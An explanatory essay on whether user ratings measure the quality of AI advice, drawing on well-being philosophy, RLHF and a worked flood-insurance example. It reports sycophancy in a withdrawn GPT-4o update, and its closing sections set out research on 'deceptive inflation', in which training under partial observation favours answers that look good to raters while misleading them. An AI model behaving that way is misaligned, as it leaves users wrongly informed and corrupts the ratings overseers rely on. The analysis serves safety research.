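# User ratings as a standard for judging AI advice

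## What a user rating is and how developers use it

A user rating is any judgment of an AI assistant's answer by the person who asked for it. It may be a thumbs up or down, a score out of five, a choice between two answers or a survey response. Developers collect ratings to find out how well an assistant works, to decide which version to release, and to train the next one. The value of a limerick depends mostly on whether the person who asked for it enjoyed it. Advice on health, money, work or relationships is harder to rate, because its value depends partly on facts the person asking may not know.

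Suppose someone asks an assistant whether their home insurance covers flood damage. The policy excludes floods, but the assistant clearly and politely answers yes. The user is relieved and gives the answer five stars.

This would be a common mistake in the United States. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, headlined a postcard *Most Homeowners Insurance Does Not Cover Flood Damage* (2025). The NFIP (2025), the federal flood insurance programme, describes focus groups in which nearly all the insurance agents said that most of their clients assume flood damage is covered. In a survey reported by Insurance Journal (2024), 56% of respondents did not know that a standard policy excludes flood damage, although respondents believed that they understood their cover well. A wrong "yes" from an assistant would therefore agree with what many householders already think and give them no reason to look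 further.

The householder's five-star rating combines three things. The first is felt satisfaction, which is how pleased the user is with the advice, whatever its actual result. The householder is pleased, and the rating records that correctly. The second is the user's belief that they got what they wanted. The householder wanted to know where they stood and believes they now do, but this belief is false. The third is fulfilment, which is whether what the user wanted actually came about, whether or not the user knows it. The householder wanted a true answer, and ultimately a house that an insurer would pay to repair, and has neither. Householders can tell by introspection that they are pleased, but only the policy document or a flood can show whether they got what they wanted.

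Users can also give low ratings to advice that helps them. An assistant that correctly answered "no, and you would need to buy separate cover" might get two stars from an annoyed householder who then buys the cover and is glad of it years later. Philosophers disagree about which of these things makes a person's life go better, but we can distinguish them without settling that question.

### How many people ask AI for advice

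Health is the best-documented field. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Fewer people use chatbots for emotional support, with Pew Research Center (2026) finding that one US adult in ten did so in February. This use is more common among younger people. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that, in a study of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support at least once and 27% had done so within the past month. A poll by Elon University and The Washington Post, reported by Newsday, found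 that 27% of Americans take personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots, but that category includes entertainment and romantic chat as well as relationship advice.

How often people ask chatbots for personal advice is less certain. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of people who use large language models regularly ask them for personal advice. Among the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% asked a chatbot about personal decisions at least a few times a week and 12% never did. The sample was small and most participants were already heavy chatbot users, so the 45% figure probably overstates how common the habit is in the wider public.

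Counting conversations instead of people gives a smaller proportion. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a random sample of a million Claude conversations and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance, which it defined narrowly as asking what one should do in one's own life. Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) quotes OpenAI statistics that put "practical guidance" at 28.8% of ChatGPT use worldwide, but this category is far broader. In the Australian conversations it analysed, about four fifths of practical guidance was related to work.

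In the Pew Research Center survey, 47% of people who used chatbots for health information called it extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful, and 5% called it not too helpful or not at all helpful. The survey did not measure whether the information was correct. The householder with the flood policy would probably also have called the insurance advice extremely or very helpful.

### Kinds of rating, and the behaviour that stands in for them

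In its design guidance for AI products, Microsoft distinguishes explicit feedback, which a user gives on purpose, from implicit feedback, which a system gathers from what the user does. Only explicit feedback is a rating as defined above, but developers often use implicit feedback instead. The two differ in who supplies them, when, and based on what information.

| Signal | Who gives it | When | What they have seen |
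|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Any user who chooses to press the button | On reading the answer, or soon after | One answer and the conversation so far |
| Score out of five | Users who respond to a request for a score | Usually at the end of the conversation | The whole conversation |
| Choice between two answers | Users to whom the developer shows two versions | Before acting on either | Both answers, side by side |
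| Follow-up survey | Users who agree to later contact | Days or weeks afterwards | The conversation and whatever has happened since |
| Rephrasing, thanking, complaining | Users who write another message | In the next message | The previous answer, and sometimes a first attempt to use it |
| Leaving | Every user, without intending a verdict | When the conversation stops | The conversation |
| Returning | Users who come back | The next day, week or month | Earlier conversations and perhaps some results |

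Only the follow-up survey and the return visit leave time for the advice to have consequences. In a trial by Luettgau and colleagues with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom, participants rated a 20-minute conversation as soon as it ended, then answered questions two to three weeks later about their well-being and whether they had followed the advice. A delay of that length helps with advice about sleep or a difficult colleague. It would do little for the householder, who would still be content three weeks later unless there had been a flood. A choice between two answers might help more if one of them said that floods are excluded, because the householder would then know that the answers conflict, though not which to believe.

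Developers turn to behaviour largely because explicit ratings are scarce, while everyone who uses an assistant leaves some trace of behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users of Meta's chatbot can leave by pressing and holding on a message. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one.

A user's reply can be hard to interpret as a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) sets out rules for labelling the messages that programmers send to coding assistants. "Thanks!" counts as satisfied, while a complaint or a new error caused by the assistant's last suggestion counts as unsatisfied. If the programmer pastes in an error without comment, the label is "cannot judge". Programming is a favourable case because bad code often fails within minutes and the programmer comes back with the error message,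 whereas bad advice about insurance produces no such message.

Dissatisfaction is also hard to detect in ordinary conversation. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could detect it from users' words, using labels supplied by the users themselves. In the English conversations, 17.8% of the labels marked dissatisfaction. On the paper's measure, random guessing would score about 17.8% and a perfect model 100%. The best models scored up to 15 percentage points above 17.8%. Users' words therefore provide only weak evidence of dissatisfaction, and even a perfect detector would show only how users felt.

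Leaving is the most ambiguous behaviour. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It wrote that it also watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. Both readings are reasonable, but someone who closes the window may have solved the problem, given up on it, or, like the householder, left with a wrong answer.

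### What developers do with ratings

The simplest use of ratings is to report quality. A developer averages the stars or calculates the share of thumbs-up ratings, and tracks the result over time. Microsoft recommends user feedback as a measure of system performance, and says it can evaluate qualities such as correctness and utility. Feedback is a more doubtful measure of correctness than of utility. A user who can run a piece of code or recognise a misspelt name is well placed to judge whether an answer is correct, but the householder asked because they did not know the answer.

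Ratings also help developers choose between versions. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference in ratings too large to be due to chance must come from the versions and not the users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes running such tests with a small number of users before a release and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Han and colleagues tested three versions of a model, each of which answered at least a million prompts, and compared how often users left a heart. The version trained hardest to earn hearts received 28% more than the baseline. An A/B test is a sound way to learn which version users prefer, but it doesn't show whether they prefer it for a good reason.

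Developers use ratings most directly in training, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, often by picking the better of two. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, since people could never read every answer that training produces. The main model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

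The people who supply the ratings for RLHF are often not users. Han and colleagues point out that the standard method relies on expert annotators who follow written guidelines and whose priorities may differ from the public's. An annotator who saw the flood question might know that standard policies exclude floods and so mark the answer down. But the annotator would have no house at stake and would not have read this householder's policy either.

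Han and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on users' reactions, to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart. They took a million examples from live conversations and raised the share with hearts from about 0.1% to 10% so the model had enough to learn from. They combined its scores with those of two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on comparisons of answers. OpenAI also combines several signals, including whether users like an answer. It added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

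### Ground truth, proxies and two kinds of error

Any evaluation needs a standard, called the ground truth, which researchers treat as correct by definition for the purposes of the evaluation. For the householder's question, the natural ground truth is the wording of the policy. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about, usually because that thing is slow, expensive or impossible to observe. Star ratings are a proxy that costs little to collect and arrives at once. Looking up every user's insurance policy would take time and money, and a question such as whether to leave a job may have no document to look up.

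Developers generally acknowledge that they are using proxies. Han and colleagues write that they do not claim to optimise "ground-truth user satisfaction" directly, and call hearts a practical proxy for it. But satisfaction is itself only an indirect measure of whether the advice worked. To justify using hearts, they compared them with retention, meaning whether a new user was still active in the second week. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher among a user's first-day reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This is useful evidence that hearts go with continued use, but retention is also a proxy, and a user who was satisfied with advice that didn't work could score well on both.

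The distinction disappears when a developer reports that 90% of answers were good because 90% of ratings were positive. The developer is then treating ratings as the ground truth, so a five-star answer is good by definition. The flood advice counts as a success, and more ratings of the same kind could not correct that.

How much harm a proxy does depends on the kind of error in it. Random error has no consistent direction. It arises when a user taps the wrong rating, is in a bad mood, or gives four stars to an answer another user would give five. Across many ratings these errors largely cancel. The typical random error in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of ratings, so a hundred times as many ratings cut it to a tenth. Systematic error has a consistent direction. If users on average rate a certain kind of answer one star too high, a million ratings will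 still average one star too high.

Some systematic errors come from who chooses to rate. Microsoft warns of reporting bias, in which users with moderate views give no feedback. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often gave them to end a chat warmly. Other errors come from how people react to what they read. The same researchers noticed that their reward model sometimes marked down appropriate refusals, because users seldom respond warmly to a refusal.

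Shared ignorance works in the same way. The surveys suggest that householders' mistakes about flood cover run mostly in one direction. If as many householders wrongly expected no cover as wrongly expected cover, their misjudgements of an assistant's answer might roughly offset each other. With mistakes mostly in one direction, a thousand householders who received the same wrong "yes" could give it a high average rating with a narrow margin of error, which would make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

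A systematic error does less damage in a comparison when it affects both sides equally, because the difference between two averages is still right if users overrate both versions of an assistant by the same amount. This is one reason A/B tests can be informative even when the scores are inflated. The errors don't cancel out when the versions differ in what misleads the raters, for example if one is more likely to tell householders that they are covered.

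## What it means for advice to serve the person who asked

A five-star rating for a wrong answer about flood insurance is a mistake only if advice can fail someone who is pleased with it. Philosophers have long disagreed about that, mostly in debates about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Derek Parfit sorted their answers into three families in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that what is best for someone is whatever would make their life happiest. Desire-fulfilment theorists hold that it is whatever would best fulfil the person's desires over their whole life. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, are good for people, and others, such as being deceived, are bad for them, whether or not they want them. Parfit did not choose between the three.

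### If only feelings count

Mental-state views hold that a person's well-being depends only on what their life is like from the inside, and hedonism is the simplest of them. Parfit thought "pleasure" was too narrow a word for what hedonism's best defenders have in mind. Quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy feel different, but people want both experiences while they are having them. Parfit used the name Preference-Hedonism for the view that one experience is better for a person than another if the person prefers it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, so Preference-Hedonism implies that thinking in torment was better for him.

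A mental-state view of well-being gives user ratings the strongest support, because users know how they feel. Even on this view, a rating at the end of a conversation is not final, because a hedonist counts the whole life. If an AI wrongly tells a householder that they are insured against floods, a flood would cause far more misery than the answer caused relief. The view differs from others in what it implies about people who never find out that the advice was wrong. If no flood comes and the householder eventually sells the house, still content, a hedonist has to say that the wrong answer did them no harm and a little good.

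Philosophers test that verdict with the case of the deceived businessman. Dan Weijers (2017), in *Deceived Businessman*, credits it to Shelly Kagan's *Normative Ethics* (1998) and uses it to compare two lives that are identical in experience. Two successful businessmen die content. One had a loving family, the respect of his town and a sound company. The other believed he had all of these, but his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him for what they could get, his neighbours feigned respect to get his donations, and his business partner was embezzling. If only mental states matter, both lives went equally well.

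Few philosophers accept that conclusion. Hawkins (2015) writes in *Well-Being* that most of them assume that more than mental states matters, and lists similar cases that they think establish this, including a man whose supposed friends secretly despise him and a woman who dies wrongly believing that an important project of hers succeeded. The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that people want actual success and love rather than a "fool's paradise", even if the illusion would feel the same. He added a practical reason that a hedonist can also accept: people base important decisions on their false beliefs.

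The businessman's story is weaker evidence than it first appears. Readers know about the affair and the embezzlement, and may be reacting to how the man would feel if he found out. Kagan also had doubts about the story's lesson. In *The limits of well-being* (1992), he examined whether facts outside a person's mind can be part of that person's well-being, and in *Me and My Life* he distinguished how well a man is doing from how well his life is going. The affair might make the businessman's life worse without making him worse off, since it changes nothing in him.

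Judging advice does not require deciding whether well-being is only a matter of how people feel, as hedonists claim. Someone who asks whether an insurance policy covers floods is asking about the policy, not their own mood, so a wrong answer fails the request even if hedonists are right. Judging advice by how the user feels fits better when the user wants a feeling, such as comfort after a bad day.

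### If the wish has to come true

James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) compares fulfilling a desire to fulfilling a clause in a contract. A clause is fulfilled when what was agreed happens, whatever the parties feel or believe. By that standard, the householder's wish for a true answer is not fulfilled.

On the simplest desire-fulfilment theory, fulfilling any of a person's desires makes their life go better. Parfit rejected this theory using an example. Suppose he meets a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal and strongly wants them to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. The theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he found implausible.

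Parfit preferred to limit the theory to desires about one's own life, and called the result the Success Theory. It differs from Preference-Hedonism only in that it also counts preferences about features of one's life that introspection cannot detect. If a man strongly wants not to be deceived, deception is bad for him even if he never suspects it. Parfit also imagined a parent in exile who will never hear from his children again. If an avalanche kills one of them, the parent's own life does not go worse on the Success Theory. But it does go worse if the children's lives fail partly because of how he raised them, because he wanted to be a successful parent and was not one.

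The exile's case resembles that of a parent who asks an assistant how to bring up a child. The parent might be delighted with the answer, follow it for years and never learn that it did harm. On the Success Theory, the advice served the parent badly, because raising the child well was the parent's own project. The stranger's case shows that an assistant has not served a user merely because something the user would welcome has happened. But if the user had asked how to help the stranger get treatment, the stranger's recovery would mean that the user had succeeded at something they were trying to do.

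Heathwood's *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006) defends a version of desire theory on which a person benefits when they want something and believe they have it, even if the belief is false. On this version, the householder does benefit for as long as the belief lasts, and the theory's verdicts are nearly the same as those of a mental-state view.

Another of Parfit's examples shows why satisfaction is hard to interpret even when the user has all the facts. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*. He stays at home and never regrets it. This doesn't show that staying gave him the better evening, because he might never have regretted the party either, and by the same reasoning each evening would then have been better than the other. To compare them, one has to know how glad he would have been in each case. Similarly, if a user takes an assistant's advice to stay in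 a job and is glad a year later, this shows that staying was tolerable or good. It doesn't show that staying was better than leaving, because the user never experienced the year they would have had if they had left.

The other example is a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful. Anyone who takes it wakes every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which is always available. If we add up fulfilled desires one by one, the addict gains something every day. Yet most people would not want to start taking the drug, and would keep regretting it if they did. Parfit concluded that a theory should count what he called global preferences, which are about a part of one's life as a whole, rather than the sum of momentary ones. A star rating at the end of each conversation is much closer to a momentary desire. Someone who consults an assistant about every small decision could be satisfied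 each time while wishing, overall, that they did not have the habit.

### If the facts had been known

Harsanyi proposed a standard that starts from people's own preferences and corrects them for ignorance. Ron has pneumonia. Drug A would work and drug B would not, but Ron believes the reverse and asks for B. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference, the one he would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them, is for A, because he wants to recover. Ron might well give five stars to an assistant that recommended B. Harsanyi thought that ethics and welfare economics should be based on informed preferences. He had made much the same distinction, between "manifest" and "true" preferences, in an earlier essay, *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*.

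Other philosophers defined the correction differently. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant information. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), described Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who feels ill and craves milk, which would make him worse. Railton imagined a second Lonnie who knows all about the first one's condition and would want him to drink clear fluids. For Railton, Lonnie's good depends on what this informed self would want for him as he actually is, thirsty and misinformed. The informed self acts as an ideal adviser who shares all of Lonnie's concerns.

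L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), held that people's satisfaction with their lives determines how well off they are, provided that it is informed and autonomous. A missing fact matters only if learning it would change the person's satisfaction. A woman who discovers that her partner deceived her for years may decide that those years were worthless to her or that they were still good, and Sumner leaves that decision to her. The autonomy requirement excludes satisfaction produced by manipulation or by having learned to expect very little. Under Sumner's conditions, the householder's five-star rating would count only if the householder would still give it after reading the policy.

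Informed preferences are an awkward standard for evaluation because nobody can observe them. Harsanyi defined a person's informed satisfaction as the satisfaction they would feel if their preferences were informed and they knew the relevant facts, and he stressed that people cannot find it by introspection. Users can therefore rate advice only by the satisfaction they actually feel.

His definition also refers to the future "as can be reasonably expected", by which he meant a set of likely scenarios with carefully chosen probabilities. So advice is judged against what could be expected when it was given, not simply by how things turned out. Suppose flood cover costs $500 a year, and a house has a 1% chance each year of $100,000 in flood damage. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, twice the premium. A householder who buys the cover gets no payout in 99 years out of 100 and might come to resent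 the advice, but it was good given what anyone could have known.

### The case for the user's own verdict

If informed preferences are hypothetical, somebody has to estimate them, and an outsider may do it badly. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that when the public interferes in someone's private conduct, it probably does so wrongly. An AI assistant is also an outsider with limited knowledge. A user who asks whether to leave a marriage has lived in it for years, while the assistant has read a few paragraphs about it, written by one spouse. If the user gives the advice to leave two stars, the most likely explanation may be that the advice was wrong for that marriage.

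The danger grows when a company makes the estimate. A developer that discounts bad ratings because users would approve if they knew better is making a claim no user can refute, since it can attribute any objection to ignorance. The developer may also profit from what it decides users would want. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Benjamin Lang (2025) responds to the related worry that someone could use such advisers to manipulate people where power is unequal. He answers that his design would exclude third-party interference if its makers honoured it, which concedes that much depends on the makers.

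Another argument, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is that nobody has studied a person's wishes more closely than that person has. This holds even when an adviser knows more about the subject, as a mechanic can know more than a driver about the engine. Sophie Bridgers, writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, goes further and argues that humans are by definition the source of information about human values. On her view, an action is not in line with human values if no human would endorse it, even under the best conditions for judging it. Harsanyi similarly held that the only way to decide whether quitting is in a drug addict's true interest is to find out the addict's own well-considered judgment, and that others must accept the answer either way.

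Critics of full-information theories add that the ideal judge may not exist. J. David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), pointed out that there are many ways to present the same facts vividly, and that these may move a person towards different choices. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that reports may not convey what a life is like to live, so a judge comparing whole lives would need to experience each one, but living one life can spoil a person's capacity to appreciate the next. If the judge forgot each life before starting another, and then recalled them all at once, the judge's reactions would be hard to trust. Sobel also suggested that such a judge might see their ordinary self as people see a future with severe brain damage, and think that self better off dead. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts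 of the Good* (1995), argued that so much information could turn someone into a different person, whose preferences would carry no special weight for the original.

Railton's design answers part of this, because the informed Lonnie is choosing for the real one, so it does not matter that he would choose differently for himself. The design does not help if the informed self looks down on the person it advises, or if its preferences depend on the order in which it learned things. A more modest reply is to add only the facts that bear on the decision. Ron needs to know which drug treats his pneumonia, and the householder needs to know about one clause in an insurance policy. Learning these facts would not make either of them a different person, and the householder is unlikely to want to be uninsured, however the exclusion is phrased. The objections are much stronger for questions such as whether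 to have children or join a monastery, where the missing information is largely what the other life would be like.

Some philosophers think that even a fully informed person's preferences don't settle what is best for them. Parfit discusses a man, invented by John Rawls, who could do important work in applied mathematics but prefers, knowing this, to spend his life counting blades of grass. On the Success Theory, counting grass could be what is best for him. An objective list theorist can say that he is mistaken about what is valuable. An assistant can tell him about the mathematics without settling who is right, but overriding him would require a confidence in an objective list of what is good that Mill's argument gives good reason to distrust.

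### Authority over ends and authority over facts

Mill described a case in which interference is justified. An officer sees a man about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him. The officer may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only dangerous, the officer should warn him and let him decide whether the crossing is worth the risk. The man has the final say on where he goes and how much danger he accepts, but not on how strong the bridge is.

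Users of AI assistants are in the same position. They are good judges of what they want, but weaker judges of the facts that determine whether they get it. The householder can settle whether they wanted to know about flood cover, but not whether the policy provides it.

Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, draws a related distinction about the annotators whose judgments are used in training. Developers can treat an annotator's judgment as evidence, whose weight depends on whether the annotator is in a position to know, for instance through first-hand knowledge or expertise. Or they can treat it as an exercise of authority, which counts because of who the annotator is. Coyne doubts that a single annotator has any such authority, but thinks a group could acquire it by being representative of the public. A user has a simpler claim to authority, because the advice concerns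 their own life.

Coyne recommends that developers split annotation into separate dimensions and decide what role the judgments play in each. Developers could do the same with user ratings, asking the user whether the answer dealt with what they wanted to know, and often asking someone holding the policy whether it was true.

Users have some authority over means as well as ends, because they often know relevant facts that the assistant lacks, such as where it hurts, how their manager reacts to criticism or what they have already tried. Mill's remark covered circumstances as well as feelings. Users' authority over ends also has limits. Harsanyi refused to count what he called spurious preferences, such as those of people who have talked themselves into a taste because it is fashionable. Still, outsiders who suspect a user of this kind of self-deception will often be wrong.

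Ends are hard to separate from facts when learning a fact changes what a person wants. Often the change is superficial. Once Ron learns about the drugs, he wants A instead of B, but he wanted to get well all along. But a householder who learns that their insurance excludes floods, and that separate cover is expensive, may stop wanting to live by the river. Someone who asks how to win back a former partner may drop the wish on learning that the partner is happily settled with someone new. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, distinguish several such processes. New beliefs alter what people value as a means. Finding out what is pleasant or unpleasant can alter what they value for its own sake. People can also deliberately cultivate new values, for example by practising an art to appreciate it better.

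An adviser who chooses which true fact to mention first can therefore influence which wish the user ends up with. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that people partly construct their preferences through interaction with AI systems. A standard that checks only whether expressed preferences are satisfied cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. A rough test is whether the user's new wish depends on how the facts were presented. If the householder would buy flood cover after any honest account of the policy, the wish comes from the facts themselves. But if one honest account of a marriage would lead a user to stay and another would lead them to leave, as Velleman's objection allows, the user's satisfaction afterwards is partly the adviser's doing.

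### Whether AI should aim at preferences at all

Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes using preferences to represent those values as the dominant technical approach. Its review of 94 papers on value alignment found that most did not define values and relied heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in. Julia Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that a machine aligned with preferences is thereby aligned with values.

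Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this approach preferentist and reject it. Part of their case concerns how researchers infer preferences from choices. The usual model, called Boltzmann rationality, is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c, E[U(c)] is the value they expect from it, and β measures how reliably they pick the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose what they expect to be best. The model allows for random mistakes, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human mistakes are often systematic, as when the wording of a choice sways people. Ignorance can also lead to wrong inferences. A program that watched Ron choose drug B, and assumed that he knew what it did, would infer that he did not care about recovering.

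Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deeper objection is that preferences rest on reasons, and on values that a ranking of options leaves out. Preferences also change, sometimes by adapting to oppressive or addictive surroundings. The researchers accept informed preferences as a partial solution, which works when people change their minds because they have learned or reasoned something. When the values themselves change, neither the earlier nor the later preferences need be better informed, so this solution can't settle which ones an assistant should serve. The researchers do not object to training on preferences for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality.

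They propose a different target for general-purpose assistants, the ideal of a good assistant, which is aware of its own ignorance, respects the user's values even when these conflict with an immediate request, and helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. This ideal gives a reason to mark down the flood answer whatever the householder thinks of it, because a good assistant would have said that it had not seen the policy.

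One reply is that somebody has to decide what a good assistant is, which brings preferences back. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on the standards, and that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences. If Bridgers is right, a standard can count as aligned with human values only if people endorse it. But endorsing a standard is different from liking an answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine users who say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories, but who might decide, after considering the law and the writers, that nobody should build one.

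The reply shows that alignment needs human judgments. It is a much weaker defense of ratings given at the end of a conversation, because people can judge a standard without knowing the facts of a particular case. For example, householders who have never read their insurance policies can still say, before they ask anything, that they want an assistant to tell them when it is guessing.

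## How hidden facts separate the rating from the result

Householders can say in advance that they want the truth about their flood cover, but when they rate the answer, they have to guess whether they got it. A wrong guess can make the rating differ from the result, even if every user is honest and careful.

### From the answer to the stars

Such a rating comes about in four steps. First, the assistant acts, perhaps by reading the policy before it answers or by guessing. Second, the user sees part of what happened, often only the answer. Third, the user forms a belief about the rest from that part, including whether the answer is true. Fourth, the user rates the answer by how good they expect it to be, given that belief.

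Raters have partial observation when they see only part of what the assistant did or of what is true. Chatbot users are usually in this position. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT answering from web pages. Users did not see what ChatGPT had read, but they could still rate its answer thumbs up or down, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train models on that feedback.

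A formula makes the steps exact. Let s stand for the full facts, meaning both what the assistant did and what is true. Let o stand for what the user observes, U(s) for how good the advice is given the facts, and B(s | o) for the probability that the user assigns to s after seeing o. Then

rating = Σ B(s | o) × U(s), summed over every s the user considers possible

error = rating − U(s), for the s that is actually the case

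The rating is an expected utility, an average of the possible values weighted by how likely the user thinks each one is. Suppose a householder asks whether their insurance policy covers floods, and the assistant says "yes". The householder thinks a correct answer deserves five stars and a wrong one deserves one, and is 90% sure that this answer is correct, so the rating is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The rating is the same whether or not the policy covers floods, because the householder sees the same answer and reasons the same way in both cases. If the policy does cover floods, the answer deserved 5 and the rating is 0.4 too low; if it doesn't, the answer deserved 1 and the rating is 3.6 too high.

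Real users do not calculate like this, and their moods and manners also affect their ratings. The formula assumes they are better raters than they are. It leaves out flattery, haste and careless rating, so any remaining error comes only from the hidden facts.

### A thousand householders

Suppose 1,000 householders ask whether their insurance covers floods, and it does for 700 of them. Assistant A tells everyone yes. Assistant B reads each policy and answers correctly.

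Householders who hear "yes" give an average rating of 4.6, whichever assistant they asked, and those who hear "no" give 3.0. The formula produces 3.0 if householders had assumed they were covered and so are only 50% sure that the "no" is correct (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.0). They could equally give that rating because they believe the answer and resent it.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
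| Users told "yes" | 1,000 | 700 |
| Users told "no" | 0 | 300 |
| Users given a wrong answer | 300 | 0 |
| Average rating | 4.60 | 4.12 |
| Average value given the facts | 3.80 | 5.00 |

B's average rating is (700 × 4.6 + 300 × 3.0) / 1,000 = 4.12, which is 0.48 stars below A's. A developer who chose between them by rating would release A and leave 300 people wrong about their insurance. A's lead also grows with the number of people it misinforms. It would be 0.16 stars if 100 policies excluded floods and 0.96 if 600 did.

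This error is systematic, so collecting more ratings only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. Suppose individual ratings of each assistant have a standard deviation of one star. If ten users rate each assistant, B comes out ahead by chance about one time in seven. With a hundred users each, that happens about one time in 3,000, and with a thousand each, practically never.

If householders trusted a "no" as much as a "yes" and were no more bothered by it, both assistants would average 4.6 and the ratings could not separate them. B would win if its users could see something that A's users could not, such as a quotation of the relevant clause. If the quotation made them certain, they would give B 5.0, but B's advantage would last only until A began to invent quotations. Ratings collected after a flood would also be different, but only from householders whose homes had flooded.

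### The return as the rater believes it

An A/B test compares two assistants, while training searches a vast range of possible behaviours for the one that earns the best ratings. Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically which behaviour this search finds when raters see only part of what happened.

Their theory uses the standard terms of reinforcement learning. A reward is a number for how good a situation is. The return, G, is the total reward over a whole episode, with later rewards sometimes counting for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions (the word has nothing to do with insurance here), and J is the average return that a policy achieves. The rater compares two episodes but sees only observations, o and o′. From each observation the rater forms a belief about what happened and works out the return to expect. The rater then prefers the first episode with probability

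P(o over o′) = σ(β × [expected return given o − expected return given o′])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). This is the Boltzmann model described earlier, with the same β, applied to what the rater believes.

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything that happened in each episode. It infers the differences in return that would explain the rater's choices and attributes them to the episodes that actually took place. It therefore learns what Lang and colleagues call the observation return, G_obs, which is the return the rater believes an episode had after seeing what it looked like. J_obs is the average of G_obs under a policy. Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF selects the policies with the highest J_obs if it has unlimited comparisons and the facts fully determine what the rater sees. The insurance example fits this theory if the assistant's words count as part of the facts. Assistant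 A has a J_obs of 4.60, but its actual average return, J, is 3.80.

Two quantities measure how far appearance and reality differ in an episode:

overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are averages over all the episodes it produces. Assistant A is overrated by 3.6 stars in 300 conversations and underrated by 0.4 in the other 700, so its average overestimation error is 1.08 and its average underestimation error is 0.28. Assistant B has no overestimation error. Its underestimation error is 0.88, mostly because 300 householders doubt or dislike a correct answer.

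Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of failure. They measure each against a reference policy, which in their main result is the truly best policy.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the reference policy, it looks better to raters (a higher J_obs) and they overrate it more (a higher average overestimation error). Deception here means systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A training process can produce that pattern without anyone planning it, so the term does not imply intent.

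A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true value, J, are both lower than the reference policy's. It gives up real value to avoid being underrated. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student's weekly hour-long meeting with an adviser. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on the past week would leave the adviser better informed but would be a poor use of the time.

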